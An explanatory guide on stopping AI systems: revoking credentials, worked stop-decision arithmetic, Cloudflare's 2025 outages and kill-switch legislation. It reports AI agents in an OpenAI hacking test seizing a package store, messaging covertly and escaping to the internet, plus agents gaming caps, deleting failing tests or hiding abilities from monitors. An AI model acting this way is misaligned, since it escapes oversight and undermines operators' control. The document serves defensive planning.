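Amazon's cloud business, AWS, explains in *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* that some temporary credentials stay valid for up to 36 hours, but that it checks the permissions behind them at every request. A rule that denies everything can therefore stop an agent within a few minutes, long before its credential expires. Staff can also deny one session and leave the others running.

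If staff remove a permission without explicitly denying it, a separate rule attached to the data may still give the agent access. According to AWS, revoking sessions affects only temporary credentials issued before a chosen time, so software that is still allowed to log in can get new ones and continue. Revoking sessions also doesn't affect permanent keys. Staff therefore have to block the agent's permissions as well as its current session.

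Older and acquired systems add delays. Many applications issue their own session token after login. Microsoft warns that Entra cannot revoke this token directly, so the application has to do it, and some applications may not check with Entra again while the token is valid. A company that keeps an older user directory on its own machines has to disable the account there too. Microsoft's software can remove accounts from some other applications automatically, but it typically runs every 20 to 40 minutes. In other applications, an administrator has to remove the account by hand.

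Shorter token lifetimes would reduce the delay. An agent that takes 5 actions a minute can take up to 300 before a 60-minute token expires, but only 75 before a 15-minute one does. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), draft voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), links the recommended lifetime to whether an organisation can revoke the token. Microsoft reports that the shorter lifetimes it tried made its services less reliable and did not eliminate the risk.

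There is no settled practice for AI agents yet. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) still asks the public how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. For now, a reasonable approach is to give short-lived tokens to agents that can make payments or delete records, and to prepare a block at the receiving system for any token that staff cannot revoke.

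### An insurer with four paths

Suppose an insurer's claims model starts approving claims it should refuse. The model acts through four paths, and only one of them, the main service, has a stop flag. The table shows how many actions can still take effect after the order to stop.

| Path | How it acts | With the flag alone | With a control on each path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main service | 30 decisions a minute until the flag works, after 1 minute | 30 | 30 |
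| Acquired company's portal | 5 decisions a minute on a token valid for another 60 minutes | 300 | 50, if staff block it at minute 10 |
| Payment queue | 900 approved claims, paid at 30 a minute | 900 | 150, if staff pause it at minute 5 |
| Nightly batch | 6,000 decisions from an old experiment | 6,000 | 0, if staff disable it before it starts |
| Total | | 7,230 | 230 |

Even if the flag works perfectly, up to 7,230 residual actions still follow. Some of these will be correct decisions, so the number of wrong ones is lower. But this total holds only if the portal cannot renew its token. If staff have not revoked the portal's right to log in, it will continue to make 5 decisions a minute after the first hour.

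The order of the steps matters when one person has to carry them out. If that person blocked the portal at minute 5 and paused the queue at minute 10, the portal would make 25 decisions and the queue would pay 300 claims, for a total of 30 + 25 + 300 = 355. Starting with the faster path is better, unless the batch is about to start. If disabling the batch takes the first five minutes and delays the other two steps by the same amount, the total is 30 + 300 + 75 = 405, far fewer than the 6,000 decisions the batch would let through.

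The insurer can use the same numbers to decide what to improve. A faster flag would prevent at most 30 actions. A way to pause the queue in one minute would prevent 120 and bring the total down to 110. The insurer could also delete the old experiment now, so that nobody has to remember it at night.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for websites, uses a machine-learning model in one of its products to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model relies on a file of features, the traits it considers in each request. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network so that the scores keep up with new kinds of attack.

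In its post-mortem, Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC, which caused the file to list many features twice. The model used about 60 features, and the software had a limit of 200. Customers' traffic passes through Cloudflare's proxy software, and when a file exceeded the limit, the newer version of the proxy crashed and returned error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked large numbers of real visitors.

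| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:28 | Customers' traffic shows the first errors |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Staff route two services around the newer proxy, which reduces the damage |
| 13:37 | Staff are confident that the bot detector's file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | Staff stop producing and distributing new files |
| 14:30 | A good file is in place and most traffic flows normally |
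| 17:06 | All services work again |

Cloudflare took three minutes to detect the failure and about two hours to find its cause. It was updating the database in stages, and only the updated part produced bad files, so the network recovered and failed again as good and bad files arrived. This led staff to suspect an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's infrastructure, also went down by coincidence.

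Besides stopping the supply of bad files, Cloudflare's staff had to distribute an earlier file and restart the proxy, because the machines already had a bad one. An off switch for the bot detector might have ended much of the harm sooner, since staff could have tried it before they were sure of the cause. Cloudflare later promised to add more such switches.

The outage also stopped some customers from changing their own settings. The login page for Cloudflare's dashboard relied on Turnstile, the company's test for telling people from bots, which had stopped working. This locked out customers who were not already logged in and had no separate access token. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that staff had similar trouble in both the November and December outages, because security systems kept them from tools they needed and some internal systems were down. By May 2026, Cloudflare had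 built backup ways for staff to get authorisation for 18 key services (Cloudflare, 2026).

An AI stop control can have the same weakness. If the retailer's stop console runs on the same machines as its agents, shutting down those machines also shuts down the console. If staff log in to the console through the gateway, blocking the gateway may lock them out. Before an emergency, staff should list everything the console needs, including its login system and network connection. For each item they might have to turn off, they should set up another way to reach the console.

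### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Seventeen days later, a kill switch triggered another Cloudflare outage. The company was increasing how much of each request its firewall could inspect, to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger amount. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so staff used a kill switch for firewall rules to turn it off.

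Staff had used this kill switch in earlier incidents and followed the written procedure. But the testing tool used an "execute" rule, which runs another set of rules, and nobody had applied the kill switch to that type of rule before. The software skipped the rule correctly, but the code that processed the results failed because it required a result from every execute rule, and the skipped rule had produced none.

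Cloudflare (2025) reports that a kill switch exposed an error that had gone undetected for many years in its older proxy. The kill switch itself worked properly; the fault was in the code that processed the results. The error did not occur in the replacement code for the newer proxy. The outage affected customers who were on the older proxy and used a common set of Cloudflare's rules. They accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served.

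The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. They reversed the change at 09:11, and all traffic was back a minute later.

This outage involved ordinary software, and the machine-learning model took no harmful action in November. But turning off part of an old system carries the same risk when that part is AI. A shutdown makes a program run code it rarely uses, and old code downstream may depend on the part that was turned off. Staff therefore need to test a control on each type of function it may have to stop, because a control that works on one type may not work on another.

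Kill switches are worth having despite these problems. *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post on the software reliability blog Surfing Complexity, still strongly favours them because every system eventually behaves in unexpected ways and operators need a way to change it while it runs.

Speed is the harder problem, since both faulty changes spread through the network too quickly for anyone to catch them. *Code Orange* describes near-instant changes as useful in many cases but rarely necessary. Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes in stages and reverses them automatically if they cause trouble. By its own assessment, this would have caught the November fault while it affected only a small percentage of traffic.

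An emergency stop is one of the few changes that need to reach every machine at once. An organisation can keep a fast route for emergencies and a gradual route for everything else, including routine switch-offs such as turning off an idle testing tool. Each routine switch-off then also tests the control on a small share of the traffic.

### Failing closed and failing open

Software that cannot reach its control fails closed if it halts and fails open if it carries on. After its outages, Cloudflare added another option, which it calls failing stale, where the software keeps using the last settings that worked. If there are none, it fails open or closed depending on which does less damage. The bot detector now fails open in that case, because letting in some bots when a score is missing does less damage than blocking everyone with an error page.

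Failing stale, or continuing to use the last value read, suits a bot detector's file but is dangerous for a stop control. Suppose the insurer's claims software loses its connection to the service that stores the flag, and the last value it read was "on". If staff then turn the flag off, the software keeps deciding claims until the connection returns.

The insurer can avoid this with a lease, a permission to act that expires unless the control service renews it. With a five-minute lease, software that makes 30 decisions a minute would stop within five minutes of losing contact, after at most 150 more decisions. A one-minute lease would limit these to 30, but a network fault lasting just over a minute would halt the main claims service. The insurer has to choose a lease length that its fallback can handle.

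When the lease runs out, the software can keep some functions running. TechTarget suggests that an agent should switch to a locked or limited mode if it loses contact with its controls. The insurer could stop payments but let the model keep sorting new claims, since an employee looks at those before anyone acts on them. It could send urgent medical claims straight to a person, because a delay might harm someone.

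An attacker who can disable the control service can halt the insurer's claims if the software fails closed, or remove the control if it fails open. Failing closed is still the better choice for payments, as long as employees can pay urgent claims another way.

### Full stops and graded restriction

A control that can only turn everything off is one that staff will hesitate to use. TechTarget recommends layers of response, from slowing an agent down or pausing one session to a hard stop that ends its programs and connections and revokes its keys. For the insurer's main service, the steps might be:

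| Step | What the model may still do | What the insurer needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | Decide claims of up to 500 dollars | A limit that the payment service enforces |
| Approval | Recommend a decision on every claim | Enough employees to approve them |
| Read only | Sort and summarise claims | Separate permissions for reading and paying |
| Full stop | Nothing | A fallback for the whole workload |

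An insurer may have too few employees to use some steps. The main service makes 30 decisions a minute, or 1,800 an hour. If an employee can check 20 claims an hour, checking every claim would take 90 people. If only 5% of claims are above 500 dollars, employees would have to check only 90 claims an hour under the cap, which five people can handle. An insurer that has not done this calculation may choose the approval step in an emergency and find that employees are approving claims without reading them.

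A full stop is easier to verify than a payment cap, because any action after it means that staff have missed a path. Under a cap, staff have to check whether each payment was still allowed. An agent may also get around a cap without breaking it, for instance by splitting a 900-dollar claim into two payments of 450. A limit on the total for each claim would prevent that, but every extra rule adds code that can fail, as the older Cloudflare proxy did.

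Some vendors now sell stop controls that work at several levels. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company. It lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and it blocks the credentials that the agent needs. The company claims that the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. Axios cites no test of this claim, and a buyer should check whether the product can block keys that an agent obtained elsewhere, such as an old payment key.

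A restriction can also begin automatically, but only if monitoring detects the problem. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, the monitoring missed half of them in all ten trials and caught only 8 every time. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face, but it made that claim after it knew what to look for.

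An hourly limit on payments, like the retailer's limit on refunds, works even if no monitor recognises an attack. If payments exceeded the limit, the insurer's system could automatically apply the 500-dollar cap and alert the person on call, who would decide whether to keep the cap or stop the service. A model that approves the wrong claims at the normal rate would not exceed the limit, so employees would also need to check a random sample of decisions.

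## Deciding who may stop the system and when

An automatic cap gives the person on call more time, but they still have to decide whether to stop the service. That decision can take longer than the stop itself, and in many of the incidents that Perez examined, the person on call never made a decision.

### Why the decision stalls

On 27 June 2026, two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff that something was scanning machines inside the company's research network. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, responders traced the scanning to agents in a test of hacking ability. The agents were using an internal store of software packages to leave each other messages and to reach other machines. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. The agents carried on until 4 July, when their traffic overloaded the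 store. Responders discovered only then that agents had administrator control of the store, which they had gained the day before the first warning.

The warning was accurate, and the responders understood roughly what the agents were doing. But scanning a network can look like normal work in a test of hacking ability, and staff apparently had no rule for deciding when it was no longer normal. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

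Uncertainty about who can stop a system also causes delay. An IT Brew article raises the question of whether the vendor or the company's chief information officer gets to shut down AI built into software the company has bought. In *AI Kill Switches*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out that whoever has technical control of a shutdown may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. The person who sees the harm may then have to persuade someone else to act. Lawmakers have not settled the matter. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) finds it unclear in the current proposals who would order a stop, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

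Even people who know they have the authority to stop the system can hesitate for fear of causing an outage. Stopping it makes the outage certain, and everyone will know who caused it, while the harm from waiting may turn out to be imaginary or may fall on customers they never meet. An untested shutdown control adds to the fear. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time.

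### What to settle beforehand

Suppose a British payments company holds suspicious transfers, and an agent decides which to release. The company has two other AI-enabled systems, and it has agreed these rules for all three:

| Path | Who may stop it without asking | Who must be told | Trigger | Who approves a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent releases held transfers | Person on call; any fraud analyst on shift | Fraud team at once; finance director within 30 minutes | Twice the usual releases in an hour, or 3 bad releases in a random check of 50 | Heads of fraud and security together |
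| Nightly job closes dormant accounts | Person on call | Customer service before 8 a.m. | More than 500 accounts on the night's list | Heads of accounts and security together |
| Supplier's agent answers customers' emails | Person on call, through the supplier's emergency number | Supplier and customer service at once | Any email that reveals another customer's data | Head of customer service and head of security, after the supplier explains the fault |

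The right to stop a path should go to the people most likely to see the harm first, even if they are junior. If the on-call engineer needs a director's approval and takes 20 minutes to reach one, a fault that costs £50,000 a minute does another £1 million of damage. Requiring a director's approval may be reasonable for a very broad stop, such as halting all payments, but the rules should let the engineer act alone if no director answers within a few minutes. Managers also have to promise in writing that nobody will be punished for a stop that followed the triggers and turned out to be unnecessary, because a single reprimand after a false alarm would probably discourage people from following the table.

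The people in the third column receive a message, but their reply is not needed to stop the system. The fraud team is notified first because it has to take over the work.

A trigger should be something staff can observe without knowing the cause. "Serious harm to customers" is unsuitable because staff could argue for an hour about whether it has happened. A trigger can be a numerical threshold or the crossing of a boundary that the system is not allowed to cross. OpenAI's planned list includes attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The activity that responders found on 27 June seems to meet both.

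Restarting a system should require approval from more people than stopping it, since a hasty restart can bring the harm back. OpenAI took the compromised software store offline on 5 July, rebuilt it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the public internet through the rebuilt store about a day later. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the agents' message board or understand its importance, so whoever approved the restart probably underestimated the problem. A second approver from outside the team might not have found the message board, but could have asked what the agents had been using the store for.

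That second approver might also come from outside the company. On 20 September an OpenAI research model in a closed training environment found a way to send questions to a public chatbot, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's Russian news report, *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. In *What Would It Take to Restart?*, Zinner (2026) asks whether a laboratory that lost control should decide alone when it is safe to try again. The same doubt applies on a smaller scale to a head of fraud whose budget suffers for every hour the agent is off. Outside review is slow and expensive, so most companies would reserve it for systems that have harmed people outside the company.

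### A rule for stopping before the facts are clear

When a trigger has not quite been met, or staff doubt the alarm, they need a way to decide how long they can afford to investigate. They can stop now, or wait until they know whether the alarm is real. If it is real, they will have to stop the system either way, so the cost of stopping is the same and waiting only adds harm. If it is false, waiting costs nothing and stopping now wastes the full cost of a stop. They should therefore stop now if

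p × h × t > (1 − p) × C

where p is the probability that the alarm is real, h is the harm per minute, t is the number of minutes until they will know, and C is the cost of stopping.

Suppose an alarm suggests that the payments company's agent is releasing fraudulent transfers. Staff think there is a 20% chance that the alarm is real, in which case the harm is £50,000 a minute. A stop would cost £200,000 in compensation, overtime and lost business. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.2 × £50,000 = £10,000 a minute. Stopping now has an expected waste of 0.8 × £200,000 = £160,000, which equals the expected cost of waiting 16 minutes. Staff should therefore stop now if they would need more than 16 minutes to find out whether the alarm is real, even though it is probably false.

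The limit depends heavily on the probability and on the cost of stopping:

| Probability that the alarm is real | Limit if a stop costs £200,000 | Limit if a stop costs £50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 10% | 36 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 20% | 16 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 50% | 4 minutes | 1 minute |

The company can work out a limit for each kind of alarm in advance, so that staff don't have to do this arithmetic during an emergency. It can estimate the probability that an alarm is real from its own records. If 10 of the last 50 alarms of one kind were real, 20% is a reasonable first estimate, though a new kind of failure will have no record.

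The rule depends on staff knowing how long the investigation will take, and their estimates are usually too optimistic. Suppose the engineers ask for 10 minutes four times in a row. The rule allows each request because it is under the 16-minute limit, but after 40 minutes the expected harm has reached £400,000, well over twice the expected waste of stopping at the start. The limit should therefore run once, from the alarm, and nobody should be able to reset it without new evidence that the alarm is false.

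It also assumes a steady rate of harm. If the rate starts at £50,000 a minute and doubles every five minutes, the limit falls from 16 minutes to about 8. And h should include only the harm that the stop would prevent. If the stop closes one of two paths, losses on the other will continue.

A stop may also cost more the longer it lasts. Suppose it costs £100,000 at once and £6,000 for every minute the agent is off while staff investigate. Each minute then saves £10,000 of expected harm, a net gain of £4,000, so it takes 20 minutes to recover the expected waste of £80,000. If the outage costs more than £10,000 a minute, stopping at a 20% probability does not pay, however long the investigation takes.

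The losses on the two sides of the formula may fall on different people. A company that counts only its own losses will set h too low when customers are the ones harmed, and will wait too long to stop the system.

The rule is least reliable for irreversible harm, because it counts harm by the minute and a single action can do all the damage at once. Suppose staff expect an answer in two minutes. Under the basic formula, the expected harm of waiting is £20,000, so they should wait. But suppose that, if the alarm is real, there is also a 5% chance that the agent will delete the only copy of a ledger in those two minutes, at a cost of £20 million. This adds 0.2 × 0.05 × £20 million = £200,000 to the expected harm of waiting. That amount alone exceeds the £160,000, so they should stop the system at once. Small probabilities like this are little better than guesses, and any price put on a life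 or the company's survival is even less reliable. When either is at risk, the trigger alone should be enough reason to stop. The exception is a system whose stop could itself kill someone, such as one that a hospital relies on. Staff need a safe way to take over from such a system before anyone can sensibly set a trigger for it.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI made pausing the default response when staff cannot dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes monitors that inspect a model's internal activity, reasoning and tool use. The monitors page the safety, security and research teams if they detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary.

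OpenAI required this monitoring for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by reward) that involved tool use. From 7 August, it also required monitoring for all other tool use by Astra, a more capable model then in development. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

Its August publications mix rules that staff were already following with plans:

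| Measure | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Severe alerts page staff at any hour | In force |
| Paged staff may end the experiment | In force |
| Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | In force |
| Staff receive an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging the activity | A goal |
| Evaluations end automatically if nobody responds to the page | In development |
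| Staff can halt all evaluations of one type across the company | In development |
| Each level of severity has its own triggers and response | In development |
| Named people or teams have the right to pause, isolate, notify outsiders and approve a restart | Planned |

The technical report lists the last two under "Changes made" but describes them in the future tense. So in August, OpenAI had a default for severe alerts but had not finished deciding who held which powers. Axios reports that the company's eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

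OpenAI has since built part of what it had planned. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that also halts output if the system itself fails. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that each research job has an identifier, and that the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. A researcher or a monitoring system can order the stop. The program that started the job may keep running, but it gets no more output from the model. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because permissions stay in temporary storage for a short time.

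A monitor can now order a stop, so a job need not keep running when nobody answers a page. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how often it has used the system or how many false alarms have led to a stop, so outsiders cannot tell whether the triggers are well chosen. The 35 seconds begin only after a person or a monitor orders a stop. If an alert takes 30 minutes to go out and responders use their full 30 minutes, an hour passes before they decide.

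The most useful part of the 30-minute rule is probably its default. On 27 June responders asked whether they had to stop the test and concluded that they did not. If the alert had counted as severe enough for the August rule to apply, they would have had to show that it was false to keep the test running. They could not have done so, because the agents were scanning the network.

Other companies should be more careful about copying OpenAI's 30-minute limit. For the payments company, waiting 30 minutes has an expected cost of £300,000, nearly twice the expected waste from stopping. If the possible harm were £10,000 a minute, the limit would be 80 minutes, and pausing after 30 would be cautious. OpenAI's rule also covers research, where a needless pause delays an experiment rather than people's wages, as it would at a payments company.

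### Whether a sudden stop causes a second incident

Delayed wages are a mild example of what critics of kill switches fear. Feldgoise and colleagues warn that a broader shutdown may cause more collateral damage or disruption, and they contrast cutting power to one chip with cutting it to a whole data centre. In ITPro, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio expects workflows to fail overnight if a model suddenly becomes unavailable. He adds that a kill switch could itself cause economic harm if triggered too aggressively or without clear standards. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) raises a similar concern about power grids and financial systems because they are so interconnected.

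TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion article by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, goes further. It argues that large organisations run thousands of connected models and services, and that shutting them all down to stop one agent would do more damage than the agent. Neither Barlet nor the article gives an example of a stop that did more damage than the agent. But the danger is real, since a kill switch set off an outage at Cloudflare in December 2025.

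In the decision rule, this second incident is part of C. A larger C justifies a longer investigation, but rarely an indefinite one. If stopping the payments agent cost £2 million instead of £200,000, the limit at a 20% probability would rise from 16 minutes to 160 minutes. The agent could still be releasing fraudulent transfers the next morning, by which time waiting would have cost more than stopping it.

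The critics mostly object to broad stops. TechRadar's article recommends a narrower stop, which revokes one agent's credentials and leaves the rest of the business alone. Feldgoise and colleagues advise finding the least disruptive measure, or combination of measures, that will halt the incident, but accept that a broad one may be justified if an agent has escaped. A company that has prepared graded restrictions can often try something less disruptive before a full stop, but it still needs a fallback for cases where only a full stop will work.

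### When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 disappeared

In June 2026 Anthropic's customers lost access to two models for a reason unrelated to their own systems. The US Commerce Department's order to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June (10:21 p.m. in London). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the full withdrawal of both models the same day and apologised for the disruption. *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, notes that British users lost access without warning.

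The government gave no details of its concern in its letter, and Anthropic disputed the danger. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that used the method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards to find a few minor software flaws that were already known, and it said other public models could find them without a bypass. Customers could not have predicted the stop by monitoring their own use of the models.

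*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, after 18 days. Perez's account puts the last stage of the restoration a day later. Nobody could have told customers on the first evening how long the outage would last. A company that had planned for an afternoon without its model would have used up its overtime budget in the first week.

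Anthropic said the withdrawn model was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but that figure does not show how many of them relied on it for their work. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers whose software could use an older one had a fallback that evening, if it performed well enough.

Legal writers drew different lessons from the episode. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality, which might let a future order affect fewer people. Rasser wants the government to have proportionate remedies between doing nothing and ordering a shutdown. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has great power over such models but no coherent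 framework for using it. Customers can do little about these problems except prepare for the next withdrawal.

### Keeping a fallback usable

In ITPro, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security advises companies to plan a fallback for their most important processes. He expects smaller companies to suffer most, because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. Barlet recommends having alternative models ready. Which fallback works depends on why the first system stopped:

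| Fallback | When it helps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Another model from the same supplier | One model is faulty or withdrawn | The supplier's whole service is down |
| A model from another supplier | The first supplier is unavailable | It repeats a fault that lies in the company's own data or tools |
| Fixed rules | Most cases are routine | They block unusual but honest customers |
| Employees | Cases need judgement | There are too few of them, or they are out of practice |

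Capacity is the easiest of these to check in advance. The payments company's agent decides 600 held transfers an hour. An analyst can check 15, so replacing the agent entirely would take 40 analysts. The 12 on shift can check 180 an hour, which would leave 1,680 transfers waiting after four hours. If two-thirds of the transfers are small payments to people the customer has paid before, the company can release those under a fixed rule. That leaves 200 an hour, which 14 analysts can check. Two more trained employees would be enough for an evening. For an outage as long as the one in June, staffing 14 desks for three shifts a day would take at least 42 people, not counting cover for days off.

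Those people also have to remember how to do the work. Analysts who have only watched an agent for a year will be slow, and new ones may never have decided a case. The company could keep them in practice by sending them a random 2% of transfers every day. This would add 288 cases and about 19 hours of work a day, but it would also provide the random check that the company uses as a trigger.

The need for current data is easy to overlook because the AI system may be supplying it. If the agent also provides the data for the screen where analysts see held transfers, that screen goes blank when the agent stops. An earlier model kept in reserve may rely on a customer table that nobody has updated since the model was replaced. Analysts need a source of account histories and fraud reports that works with the agent off. They also need to know which records the agent has changed since the first suspicious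 release. If it has wrongly marked a payee as verified, an analyst who trusts the mark will release the next fraudulent transfer by hand.

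## What laws and official guidance require

A supplier may withdraw a model because a government ordered it to, as Anthropic did in June, and a regulator may ask a company to show that it can stop its own system. Some of these demands rest on binding law, such as financial regulators' long-standing rules on automated trading and the European Union's general law on AI. But in late 2026, most texts about shutting AI down were still bills or voluntary advice.

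### Trading rules in force

The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, applies to brokers that send orders directly to an exchange. They must have controls that catch faulty or oversized orders before the exchange receives them, and they must document those controls. The rule also covers old code, as the SEC's case against Knight Capital showed.

In the EU, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders immediately. A firm can do this without knowing the cause of the fault. Cancelling does not reverse completed trades or prevent the algorithm from sending new orders, so the firm also has to stop the algorithm or cut its connection.

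These rules are a useful precedent for AI, but trading is an easier case. A trading firm knows which exchanges it is connected to, so it knows where to send the cancellation. A refund agent's outputs may end up in a queue, a spreadsheet or another company's software, and there may be no list of these places.

### The EU AI Act

Duties under the EU AI Act depend on the kind of system and whether a company develops or uses it. Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable models. As TechRadar points out, Article 55 requires them to assess and reduce risks continuously, protect the model and its infrastructure, and report serious incidents promptly, but it does not mention an off switch.

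A company that uses AI in its own business should look instead at the provisions on high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 14 covers human oversight, including the ability to interrupt a system. Article 20 covers the corrective action providers must take, and Article 26 covers deployers' duties, including the duty to suspend use. The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, changed when these duties begin. They did not yet apply in late 2026, so a company should take its deadlines from the amended text.

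Article 111 of the EU AI Act covers systems already on the market. Whether the high-risk duties apply to an older system can depend on later significant changes to its design. This may discourage the owner from changing the system, even to make it safer. Before adding a stop control to an old high-risk system, a company should ask its lawyers whether the change would bring the system under these duties. A control outside the system, such as a network block, seems less likely to raise the question.

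The company also needs a dated record of every modification. If an engineer replaced the model three years ago as a temporary fix and wrote nothing down, the company may not be able to show which rules apply.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. PolicyRisk's tracking page for the bill, *AI Kill Switch Act*, listed it as in committee at the end of August. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

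The bill would bind a company that meets three conditions:

- It runs a covered technology, or a system that contains one.
- It offers that technology to others, for example as a hosted service.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

A covered technology is an AI system of any age whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at market prices. These conditions describe a large developer, so they would exclude the retailer in the refund example, which uses a model but does not sell access to one. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after, so they could later cover more companies.

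A covered company would have to be able to do four things: stop the model from producing output, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the model down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving dependent work to a backup. If a covered incident occurred, the Secretary could order the company to take proportionate action, including any of those four actions.

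| Step | Time allowed in the bill |
|---|---|
| The Secretary requires covered companies to have the four abilities | 90 days after the bill becomes law |
| The company reports a covered incident | 15 days after learning of it |
| The company carries out an order | No fixed time |
| The company preserves the model's weights and records, notifies users and confirms that it has obeyed | As soon as practicable |
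| The company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
| The Secretary answers | 5 days after the request; silence counts as a refusal |
| The company asks a court to review the order | 60 days after the order |

The order stays in force while the Secretary reconsiders it, and the bill does not give the developer's customers their own right to appeal. If the developer waits the full 48 hours and the Secretary takes the full five days, a week passes before the Secretary decides, so customers would need a fallback that can last longer than a week.

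After a company confirms that it has obeyed a shutdown order, the bill requires the government to verify this through an audit, usage data, an inspection or another forensic review. The bill does not require a trial shutdown beforehand, although the Secretary's rules might. Companies could face penalties of up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions and up to $2 million a day for other violations.

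A technical defect is not a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This encourages quick repairs but gives the company little reason to search for defects, because it could apparently first discover a missed path when an order fails and still have 30 days to close it.

### When the US government could order a stop

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Ted Lieu's office, 2026) describes a power to slow or shut down systems that can cause catastrophic harm. Under the text of the bill, however, the Secretary must first determine that a covered incident has occurred. One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. An order based on this kind of incident would come too late to prevent that harm.

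The other kinds, which can come earlier, are interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a model's concealment of its abilities or actions from a monitor, and loss of control. The bill defines loss of control as a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this could include an agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program. An order must be proportionate, which would probably rule out a shutdown for something so minor, but the developer would have to comply with the order before challenging it.

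None of this applies to events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment but does not define "other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were being tested when they broke into Hugging Face. The government could argue that they were no longer in a controlled environment once they escaped, while a developer could reply that the whole episode was part of a structured test. The sponsors should clarify this, because several of the most serious incidents of 2026 began in tests.

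Two other proposals are less developed or have less clear effects. ITPro reports that the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced on 15 September, would have the standards agency NIST develop standards and best practices for controlling agents. These could eventually give deployers a common way to test stop controls, but deployers would only have to have a stop control if another law or a contract required it. Representative Tom Kean Jr, a Republican, introduced an AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September. Eight days earlier, the Senate had blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill of the same name.

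### The United Kingdom

British legislators tried to add an emergency shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services. Labour MP Alex Sobel's amendment would have allowed regulations to give ministers "last-resort powers" in an AI emergency. Ministers could then have ordered the shutdown of data centres or of AI systems in them. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, the amendment was aimed at a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security.

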